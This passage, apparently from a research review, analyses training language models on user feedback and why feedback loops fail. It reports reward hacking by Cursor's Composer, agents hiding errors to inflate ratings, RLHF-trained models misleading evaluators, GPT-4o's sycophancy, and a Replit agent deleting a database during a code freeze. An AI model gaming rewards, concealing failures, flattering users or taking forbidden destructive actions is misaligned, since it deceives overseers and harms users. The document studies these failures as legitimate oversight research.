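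The weights help when one label is much more common than the other. If 95% of ratings are thumbs-up, a developer can give each thumbs-down 19 times the weight so that both groups count equally. *SLIME* (2026) notes that KTO can handle extreme imbalances.

In its original experiments, KTO, which learns from single judgements, matched or outperformed methods that need comparisons. But when one person compares two answers, their generosity applies to both and doesn't affect which one they prefer. No loss function can restore this advantage to single judgements, where an answer can earn a good label because it reached an easily pleased user.

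### Who gives feedback and who does not

Few users rate a chatbot's responses. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and evidence that asking too often makes users less satisfied. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages.

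Estimates of how often users give written feedback depend on what counts as feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which fewer than 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback, some of it as vague as "wrong". In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o classified 26.5% of the messages in WildChat as renewed attempts with feedback, a category that includes any message that refines or clarifies the original request. It classified only 1.25% as praise.

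People may stay silent because feedback is hard to give. *Feedback by Design* draws on interviews with 16 regular chatbot users and identifies four barriers, including that people often can't verify an answer. In a second study, 20 people gave more and better feedback through an interface designed to lower these barriers. Developers can therefore change who responds by changing the interface, but an interface can't give people knowledge they will only gain later.

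A low response rate does harm mainly when the people who respond are not typical. Suppose that 40% of 10,000 users are satisfied, and that 3% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The developer receives 120 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, for an approval rate of 67%. Now suppose an update gives the chatbot a warmer tone, which leads 4% of satisfied users to rate it. The approval rate rises to 73% and the number of thumbs-up rises by a third, even though the update satisfied no additional users.

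Cai and Li offer a partial remedy for careless ratings. The developer shows users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If people in general prefer the stronger model's answer with probability p, a user picks it with probability

1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. With p = 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. A long enough record of choices shows which users are which, and the developer trains only on the attentive ones.

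With this method, a developer can't easily distinguish careless users from those with unusual taste. Someone who reads both answers closely but often prefers the weaker model's style might choose the stronger model's answer only half the time, as a careless user would, and the developer would discard that person's labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account where average preferences differ. Filtering also doesn't account for people who never respond.

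### Training chatbots on users' reactions

Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on heart reactions from users of a live product. They fitted a reward model to a million messages from Meta's chatbot to predict whether a message would get a heart, and counted every message without one as a negative example. They raised the share of messages with hearts in this dataset to 10%, or about 100,000 messages. At the natural rate of 0.1%, collecting that many hearts would take about 100 million messages.

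The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. They compared the versions in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a product. Each version answered at least a million prompts. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

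If the starting rate was about 0.1%, the larger gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The training that produced them made the chatbot's answers more positive and "bubbly" in general. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell too. People rarely put a heart on a refusal, even a justified one, and an attempt to filter such cases out of the data barely helped. Too much optimisation also made the model end messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart as they say goodbye.

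Before this training, predicted hearts had correlated at 0.95 with the change in actual hearts across ten versions of the chatbot. But none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation didn't show how reliable the prediction would be for a model trained to maximise predicted hearts.

#### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer loop at Meta, for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions in succession. For each one, it sampled recent conversations, asked trained annotators which answers were more engaging, updated the reward models, and trained a new chatbot.

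Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% in depth (how much active users used them). Training on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older prompts raised depth by 10.6%.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model fitted to user conversations gave its answers a 70.7% win rate over the previous version's, well above the usual 50–65%, but depth fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. This is over-optimisation in a live product, and the team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

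The team tested five signals from users: continuing within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. It kept continuing and thumbs-up, which agreed closely with the reward model trained on annotators' preferences. But it used them only to help choose which sampled answers the next model should imitate, and not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues give four reasons:

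- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, have very different ratios of good to bad ratings from others, so a reward model can score the activity instead of the answer.
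- A reward model can pay too much attention to how happy the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

These are good reasons for caution about thumbs-up ratings, but the A/B tests measured how much people used the characters. Someone can talk to a character every day without being better off. The experiment shows that a company can repeatedly improve a product on a measure taken from real use, but a week of engagement data can't show whether people would endorse that measure.

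### Learning from what users write next

A complaint contains more information than a thumbs-down because it can explain what went wrong. Jin and colleagues used complaints to train the small version of Llama 3.1. When a WildChat user objected to an answer, the model rewrote it to address the objection. The researchers then used DPO to make the rewrite more likely than the original. They also gave the model a short description of each user's preferences, based on that user's past conversations.

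OpenAI's o3 judged the trained model's answers against ChatGPT's original ones from the user's point of view. Training raised the model's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%. When the model was instead trained on new answers it had written without seeing the users' objections, its win rate still rose to 46.3%. The users' comments therefore accounted for fewer than 6 of the 19.5 points gained. In a test with ten people, who each judged 50 replies, the model trained on users' comments beat the starting model 72.6% of the time.

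The data came from old logs, so the training was open-loop. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training conversations with answers from Llama, so some users' objections may have concerned faults the new answers didn't have. Variety among users helped, since comments from 1,268 people gave better results than the same amount of data from ten.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had less success. They asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite answers that users had criticised, either with or without seeing the criticism, and trained two small models to imitate the rewrites. With WildChat data, showing GPT-4o mini the criticism raised the score of one trained model, Mistral-7B, from 5.8 to 6.3 on a test of short questions. But it lowered that model's score from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. The other model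 showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

They also tried KTO on praised and criticised answers, again with mixed results. Praise was a poor guide in some cases, because users often praised a chatbot for giving in to a harmful request.

#### Can a judge recognise a useful correction?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation in such experiments understates the value of the feedback. They had two models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. In cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem,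 an AI judge that hadn't seen the feedback picked that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

One objection is that the researchers counted a problem as fixed if the revision addressed the feedback, which favours a model that has read the feedback. Another AI judge decided whether it did, and agreed only weakly with a human check on the real conversations. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which they inserted known errors into good answers. There, the judge agreed much more strongly with human checks, and feedback still helped. The larger model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without it.

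In Liu and colleagues' results, the reward model preferred the answer written with feedback to one written from scratch 19% of the time when it saw only the original request, and 48% of the time when it also saw the user's complaint. Much of the apparent harm from feedback therefore came from not showing the reward model what the user wanted, though 48% is still no evidence of a benefit.

This matters for training because developers use other judges to decide which feedback to trust. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. In their experiment, the gain was 23.4 points with this filtering and only 2.5 without it. Nie and colleagues kept the user signals that agreed with their annotators. Such checks remove a lot of noise, but they can also remove feedback that would have shown the developer that the existing judge was wrong.

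Some feedback is also valid only for the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a model to filter out such cases, and it classified only 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest may still be valuable, but developers need to use it for personalisation rather than to train one model for all users.

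### Learning from whether the work succeeded

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published two accounts of training on live use. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

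0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making only suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

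Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking it against a set of tests. They prefer real users to simulated ones because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

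Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky ones. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs data had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions, and neither signal measured when a question was worth the user's time.

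Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done notice when a model fails them. That is plausible for programming, where bad code tends to cause trouble eventually. They also point out that if a reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, but both of Composer's tricks arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted.

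#### Agents that get one verdict per task

An agent that works for hours may receive only one judgement at the end. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an agent that writes lessons from each attempt into a searchable memory, while the underlying model stays unchanged. The agent attempted 97 banking tasks four times each, with simulated customers. When it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times that of the agent without memory.

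The agent was retrying the same tasks, in some cases after seeing the solution, so the experiment mainly shows that it can avoid repeating a mistake. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, instead retrained the agent as it worked through a series of different tasks. A single attempt may show what went wrong without showing a better approach, so after the user gave feedback, the agent made seven more attempts in a saved copy of the original files. The untrained version of the model turned the feedback into a rubric and scored these attempts, and the scores served as rewards.

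Across 1,800 research tasks, this method raised the average score by 10.7 points compared with an agent that didn't learn, while training on the single attempt raised it by 5.6. Across 2,000 office tasks, the method raised the average score by 4.5 points, while training on the single attempt lowered it by 0.4. In a shorter test, the method still helped when most of the feedback was misleading.

The users in this experiment were models with detailed grading criteria, and they gave a score and a comment after every task. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this is idealised. Real users would give feedback far less often. The method also relies on an AI judge to extend one person's feedback to seven results the person never saw.

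### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that passed its tests with real users but behaved badly after release. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

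The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It also thinks memory can increase sycophancy in some cases.

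Before the launch, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the few users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' doubts because the results from the prompt tests and the A/B test were good.

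The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night, to reduce the harm, the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives in every conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

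OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These commitments did not include dropping thumbs data as a reward, and OpenAI said the signal was still often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

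The A/B test was a weak check because it used some of the same evidence as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it serves people better. The same would apply to the conversations with Claude in which users gave high ratings to potentially disempowering replies. The expert testers could notice the problem because they weren't relying on users' approval.

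In an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes in combination, so the case doesn't show that thumbs data alone caused it. Real use can expose faults as well as hide them, and this one came to light within days once many more people had the model. Developers can also learn things from written complaints about flattery that they can't learn from a count of thumbs-up ratings.

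Developers have since differed on whether to train directly on user feedback. Nie and colleagues did not use thumbs-up ratings directly in reinforcement learning, citing ChatGPT's sycophancy. Cursor trains directly on users' responses many times a day, but a programmer who accepts bad code will often find out when it fails to run. Someone who is told that a weak business plan is brilliant may give the chatbot a thumbs-up long before a bank rejects the plan.

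## When the feedback loop cannot be closed

The feedback loop cannot be closed when nobody can supply a usable judgement in time to correct the model. A judgement is usable if it reflects how the model's behaviour affected people, and it comes in time if the developer can act on it before the harm it should prevent. The loop can still be closed when, for example, a bank rejects a business plan that a chatbot praised, because the business owner can tell the developer that the praise was wrong. That judgement comes late, but the developer can use it.

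There are six common causes, and several can apply at once. Each has a substitute that supplies part of what is missing.

| Cause | Example | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can't see what the model did | An agent hides an error message | Fuller records and direct checks of the result |
| The judge can't assess it | A model argues well for a wrong answer | AI assistance and checkable tasks |
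| The result comes too late | A passenger relies on a refund rule that doesn't exist | Written rules and earlier checks |
| The harm is too rare | One conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong | Staged release and automatic screening |
| Nobody can undo the act | An agent deletes a company's database | Human approval before the act |
| The judge isn't the person harmed | A landlord rates advice about a tenant | Written rules and raters from the affected group |

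### The judge cannot see what the model did

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what preference training does when raters see only part of an AI system's behaviour. In one example, an agent must install a graphics card's drivers and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. The rater sees only a log of messages. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failed CUDA installation leaves nothing in the log.

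With one choice of numbers for the example, the possible outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | True value | Value to a rater who reads the log |
|---|---|---|
| The drivers and CUDA both install | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops after installing the drivers | 1 | −2 |

The last two outcomes produce the same log, which shows only that the drivers installed. A rater who thinks the two outcomes are equally likely gives that log their average value, −2.

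Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time. An agent that reports its errors averages 3.5, and the rater values it correctly. An agent that hides its errors averages only 3 but appears to average 4.5, so training on this rater's labels teaches the agent to hide them. Hiding stops looking better only if the rater believes that a silent log conceals a failure at least five times out of six.

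Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it makes raters overestimate its value more than they overestimate the truly best policy's, and if it also looks better to them than the best policy does.

More suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem. Suppose that CUDA installs only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, and that the rater is 90% sure a silent log conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full error messages is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the rater scores a visible failure higher than a silent log. This is overjustification, in which a policy gives up true value so that raters underestimate it less.

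Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best to raters is not truly the best, it must show at least one of two failures: compared with the truly best policy, its average overestimate is larger or its average underestimate is smaller. This follows because the gap between a policy's apparent and true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its gap is larger. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, a log that depends only on what happened, and raters whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, based on the values they expect. It covers both DPO and classical RLHF.

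A developer who knew what raters believed when they read each log could correct for those beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea by treating each label as a judgment of what the rater thinks the AI did, instead of what it actually did. In small tests by Lang and colleagues, accounting for raters' beliefs produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. The method can't recover everything, because different behaviors can produce the same log. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the labels reveal only an average value for the two.

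It is simpler to show raters the agent's commands, or to run a program that tests whether CUDA works. But sometimes even a complete record lacks the information needed to judge the agent's work.

#### When a complete record is not enough

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give the example of a coding agent that has to update service A. It reaches the service through an alias, a name that the computer system translates into a destination. In one run the alias leads to service A, and in another it leads to service B. Every command and reply is the same in both runs, but only one of them updated the right service. Their argument runs as follows:

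1. Two possible runs leave identical records.
2. One run met its goal and the other did not.
3. A monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict.
4. Therefore the monitor is wrong about at least one of them.

The argument is valid, and it applies to both human and AI monitors. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. But someone has to show for each system that such a pair of runs can occur. In this example, an authenticated identity for the service would remove the problem. Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for the point where such outside information enters.

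The argument doesn't establish that the outside information must come from a person. Li and colleagues report that early in 2026 about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that doesn't exist. Nobody can recognise a well-made fake reference by reading the paper, but a program can look it up. Li and colleagues accept that developers can automate such checks. Their claim that human judgement is indispensable rests on a separate premise, that only people or institutions can authorise the goals of a system meant to serve people. That premise is plausible, but it doesn't imply that a person has to check any particular answer.

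The argument about records matters for preference labels. Two people can have the same conversation with a chatbot and follow the same advice, which helps one and harms the other because of an illness neither mentioned. A judge who reads only the transcripts can't label both correctly. This gap would remain even if labels revealed people's values perfectly, since the missing fact is about their circumstances.

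### The judge cannot assess what the model did

A rater can have all the evidence and still fail to see that an answer is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether preference training makes this more likely. The models tested had about 7 billion parameters and are much less capable than current ones.

One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it with PPO against a reward model fitted either to general chatbot preferences or to people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded another model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

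The researchers then had 35 experienced readers judge answers. The readers could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Result | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
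|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The second wrote programs that were harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators devised. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, so they had not become lazier.

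In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. A model trained under these conditions can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

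Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the task-specific reward. They made only small checks of the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problems.

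The question-answering experiment is therefore partly another case of a judge that couldn't see the evidence, because the reward models lacked the passages. But the human evaluators had the passages and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. This shows that people can miss persuasive errors when they have three minutes to check an answer, but not how often ordinary preference training produces such errors. Chandna and colleagues think the original study probably exaggerated the effect, though they agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

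Casper and colleagues classify the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental limit of RLHF. They cite a study in which people missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time.

#### Can AI assistance help?

One reply is that AI can help people judge. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Proponents hope each system will expose errors in the other's case that the judge would otherwise miss.

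*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people. Each question was about a little-known scientific or technological development and had one true and one false answer. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking with a single AI adviser, which might argue for either answer, didn't help. The best method combined several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

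These are real gains, but guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a label from one judge who had read a debate would still be wrong about 42% of the time. Other results are also mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with a single adviser. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which several kinds of AI assistance gave people no overall advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that AI critics help people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes invent problems. It also cites evidence that oversight methods, including debate, succeed less often as the system being overseen becomes stronger.

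Debate can also help an AI judge during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, a critic played by the same model argued against each solution before the judge decided. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers instead, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic also kept the judge reliable for longer, whereas without it the model soon learned to get wrong solutions approved.

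In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to favour. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words, which can also prevent it from explaining a subtle error. They could see these problems because a program supplied the right answers. A developer using debate for advice about a career or a relationship would have no such program.

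For that reason, developers prefer checkable tasks where they can find them. But a check covers only what its author thought to test. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed two simple tests and still failed harder ones. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of AI agent research, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note that a substantial share of the successes reported on SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, came from weak tests or leaked training data.

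### The result comes too late

Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger they could claim a discounted fare after the trip, which the airline didn't allow. The passenger had no reason to doubt this at the time and could sincerely have given the chatbot a thumbs-up.

Whether a judgement arrives too late to be useful depends partly on how quickly the model changes. At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, a judgement that takes six months would arrive nearly 900 versions later. The judgement would still be useful if the current version gave the same advice, but the harm to everyone who had followed that advice in the meantime would already have happened.

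Delay also makes a result harder to interpret. If an agent fails after a thousand steps, the failure doesn't show which step caused it. Chen and colleagues find throughout their survey that a single judgment of success or failure becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by scoring intermediate steps. But somebody has to decide what counts as progress, and if the evaluation rests on the same assumption as the training, it won't reveal a mistake in that assumption.

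The hindsight simulation that Liang and colleagues propose replaces the delayed result with a predicted one, so it is only as good as the prediction.

In the Air Canada case, checking the chatbot's answer against a written rule would have worked better than either. The airline already had a policy on fares, so a person or a program could have made the comparison before the passenger bought anything. Such checks are often possible for questions about refunds, benefits or opening hours, but not when someone asks whether to leave a job, because no written source can show how that will turn out.

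### The harm is too rare

Suppose that a chatbot causes a certain harm in one conversation out of 10,000, and that a rater always recognises it. If the harmful conversations occur independently, the chance of seeing at least one in n rated conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the developer needs about 30,000 rated conversations to have a 95% chance that at least one of them is harmful. If users rate only 1% of conversations, collecting that many ratings takes about 3 million conversations, of which an average of 300 will be harmful.

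The calculation assumes that harmed users leave ratings as often as everyone else. If they are ten times less likely to leave one, the developer needs 30 million conversations. A single example also has very little effect on a reward model. Collecting 100 examples would take about a million rated conversations, or 100 million in total if users rate 1% of conversations.

This isn't an obstacle for the largest chatbots. A product with 100 million conversations a day could collect 100 rated examples daily, although about 10,000 conversations a day would be harmful. At the same rates, a hospital whose chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day would wait about eight years for a 95% chance of one rated example, so it can easily miss a harm that the larger developer would detect.

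Staged release, in which a small group of users gets a new model first, limits the damage from common faults but is much less useful for rare ones. A first stage of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten harmful ones, but if 1% of conversations are rated, the developer has less than a 10% chance of seeing a rating for any of the ten. A first stage that reveals no harm is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to release to everyone.

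Developers can instead have a model screen every conversation. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that the screener catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. People then have to read about 10,000 conversations instead of a million, although 99% of those they read are harmless. The screener can detect only harm that leaves some sign in the text, and a polite conversation may contain no sign that the user later took a wrong dose.

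A developer can also create rare situations with testers or simulated users instead of waiting for them to occur. But somebody has to think of each situation first, and the same is true of written rules.

### Nobody can undo the act

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database without authorisation during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Feedback on such an act can't restore the data if nobody has a backup.

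An agent can't be trained on its first failure before that failure happens, and the labels collected before then can make it more likely. Suppose an agent can save time by skipping a backup before it changes a database. Each skip saves time worth 1 point, but one in 1,000 destroys data worth 5,000 points, so skipping loses an average of 4 points per task. Yet there is about a 61% chance that 500 tasks in a row pass without data loss. In that case, the faster agent gets the better label on all 500 tasks, and training on those labels makes it skip backups more often.

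The developer gets a label against the shortcut only after the agent has destroyed someone's database. Training on that label can protect other people's databases, but it comes too late to save that one. If a harm affected everyone at once, there would be no later users to protect.

Developers can collect such failures safely by letting an agent work in a copy of the real system. But the copy has to reproduce whatever makes the act dangerous. If an alias pointed to a test database in the copy and a live one in the real system, a command that was harmless in training would be destructive in use.

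Written rules help only if something enforces them. The code freeze was already a rule, and the agent broke it. Removing the agent's permission to delete anything would have been more reliable, but it would also have prevented legitimate work that requires deletion.

#### Approval before the act

The remaining option is for a person to approve dangerous actions in advance. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when to involve a person as a game between the person and an AI agent. It proves that minimal oversight can be compatible with safety guarantees under certain conditions on how the two interact.

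Li and colleagues offer a simple formula for spacing checks. If each step is correct with probability p, provided that the steps before it were correct, then a stretch of L steps is entirely correct with probability pᴸ. To keep this at or above a target τ, the longest permitted stretch is

L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

If each step is 95% reliable and the target is 50%, the limit is 13 steps, since 0.95¹³ is 51% and 0.95¹⁴ is 49%. The limit rises to 68 if each step is 99% reliable. It falls to 2 if each step is 95% reliable but the target is 90%.

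The formula is correct, but it doesn't show that frequent checks make a task safer. Li and colleagues consider a task of 100 steps and a checker who corrects 99% of faulty stretches. With a check every 13 steps and one at the end, the chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. With only the final check, the limit is 1.0%. They point out that these limits describe different events, because an agent can sometimes repair an error that an earlier check missed, so they don't show which schedule is better.

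The better reason to check early is that a final check comes too late for some errors. If an agent deletes a database at step 20, even a perfect reviewer at step 100 can't correct it. Checking every 13 steps wouldn't help either, because the second check comes at step 26. A developer should therefore put checks right before dangerous acts, as Li and colleagues also recommend, and use the formula only for the work in between. The formula treats a typing error and a deletion as equally serious unless the developer sets a different target for each.

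Checking whether an agent is really 95% reliable also requires feedback. Somebody has to judge a large number of steps, which is difficult when the evidence is hidden or hard to assess.

The person approving an action also may not improve the decision. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two working alone. People miss errors and sometimes overrule correct answers. They also need enough time and information to judge each request, so approval works best for a small number of actions whose dangers are easy to explain, such as deleting data or sending money.

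### The judge is not the person harmed

A landlord who asks a chatbot how to keep a tenant's deposit may rate an answer highly because it works, even if the tenant was entitled to the money. The landlord saw the whole answer, understood it and learned the result quickly, but the tenant never used the chatbot and so couldn't rate the answer. Collecting ratings from more landlords wouldn't add the tenants' views.

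The harm can also reach people who don't know that AI played a part. The consulting firm Deloitte produced a report for the Australian government that quoted a passage from a court judgment that AI had apparently invented. The error became public only after a university researcher alerted the media. Someone at the firm could have been satisfied with the draft, and the researcher who found the problem had no connection with the AI tool.

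One substitute is to ask people in a similar position to those affected. A developer could have tenants rate answers written for landlords, which would probably expose advice that helps landlords break the law. These raters still wouldn't know the circumstances of the tenant affected by a given answer. Where tenants' and landlords' interests conflict, the developer would also have to decide how to weigh their ratings.

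Written rules can protect people who are absent from the conversation, for example by forbidding a model to help anyone withhold money they owe. These rules apply from the first conversation and don't depend on a complaint. But the people who write them have to foresee the harm, and a landlord asking for help can leave out the facts that would make a rule apply.

Complaints and courts can address cases that the rules missed. For example, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Decisions like this give companies a reason to correct their systems. But legal action is slow, and it helps only people who discover the harm and can trace it to somebody.

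The anchor framework doesn't fill this gap. Li and colleagues distinguish the people whose interests a system should serve from the "principal", the person or institution with authority to set its goal. Their checks measure whether the system has drifted from the principal's goal, and the researchers leave society to judge whether that goal is legitimate. An assistant that faithfully served landlords at their tenants' expense could pass every check.

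## When the model can influence the people who rate it

Training on people's judgements can do harm even when the judgements arrive in time and come from the people affected, because a model's answers influence the people who rate them. Training makes answers that raise ratings more common, including those that do so by misleading or changing the rater.

A model can influence a rater's judgement or the preferences behind it. Suppose the café owner from the earlier examples rates a flattering review highly because the chatbot has convinced her that the room seats enough customers. Her judgement is mistaken, and she would change it if somebody counted the seats with her. Now suppose a year of using the chatbot has led her to care more about encouragement than accuracy. She knows the room has too few seats but still prefers the flattering review, so counting them won't change her rating.

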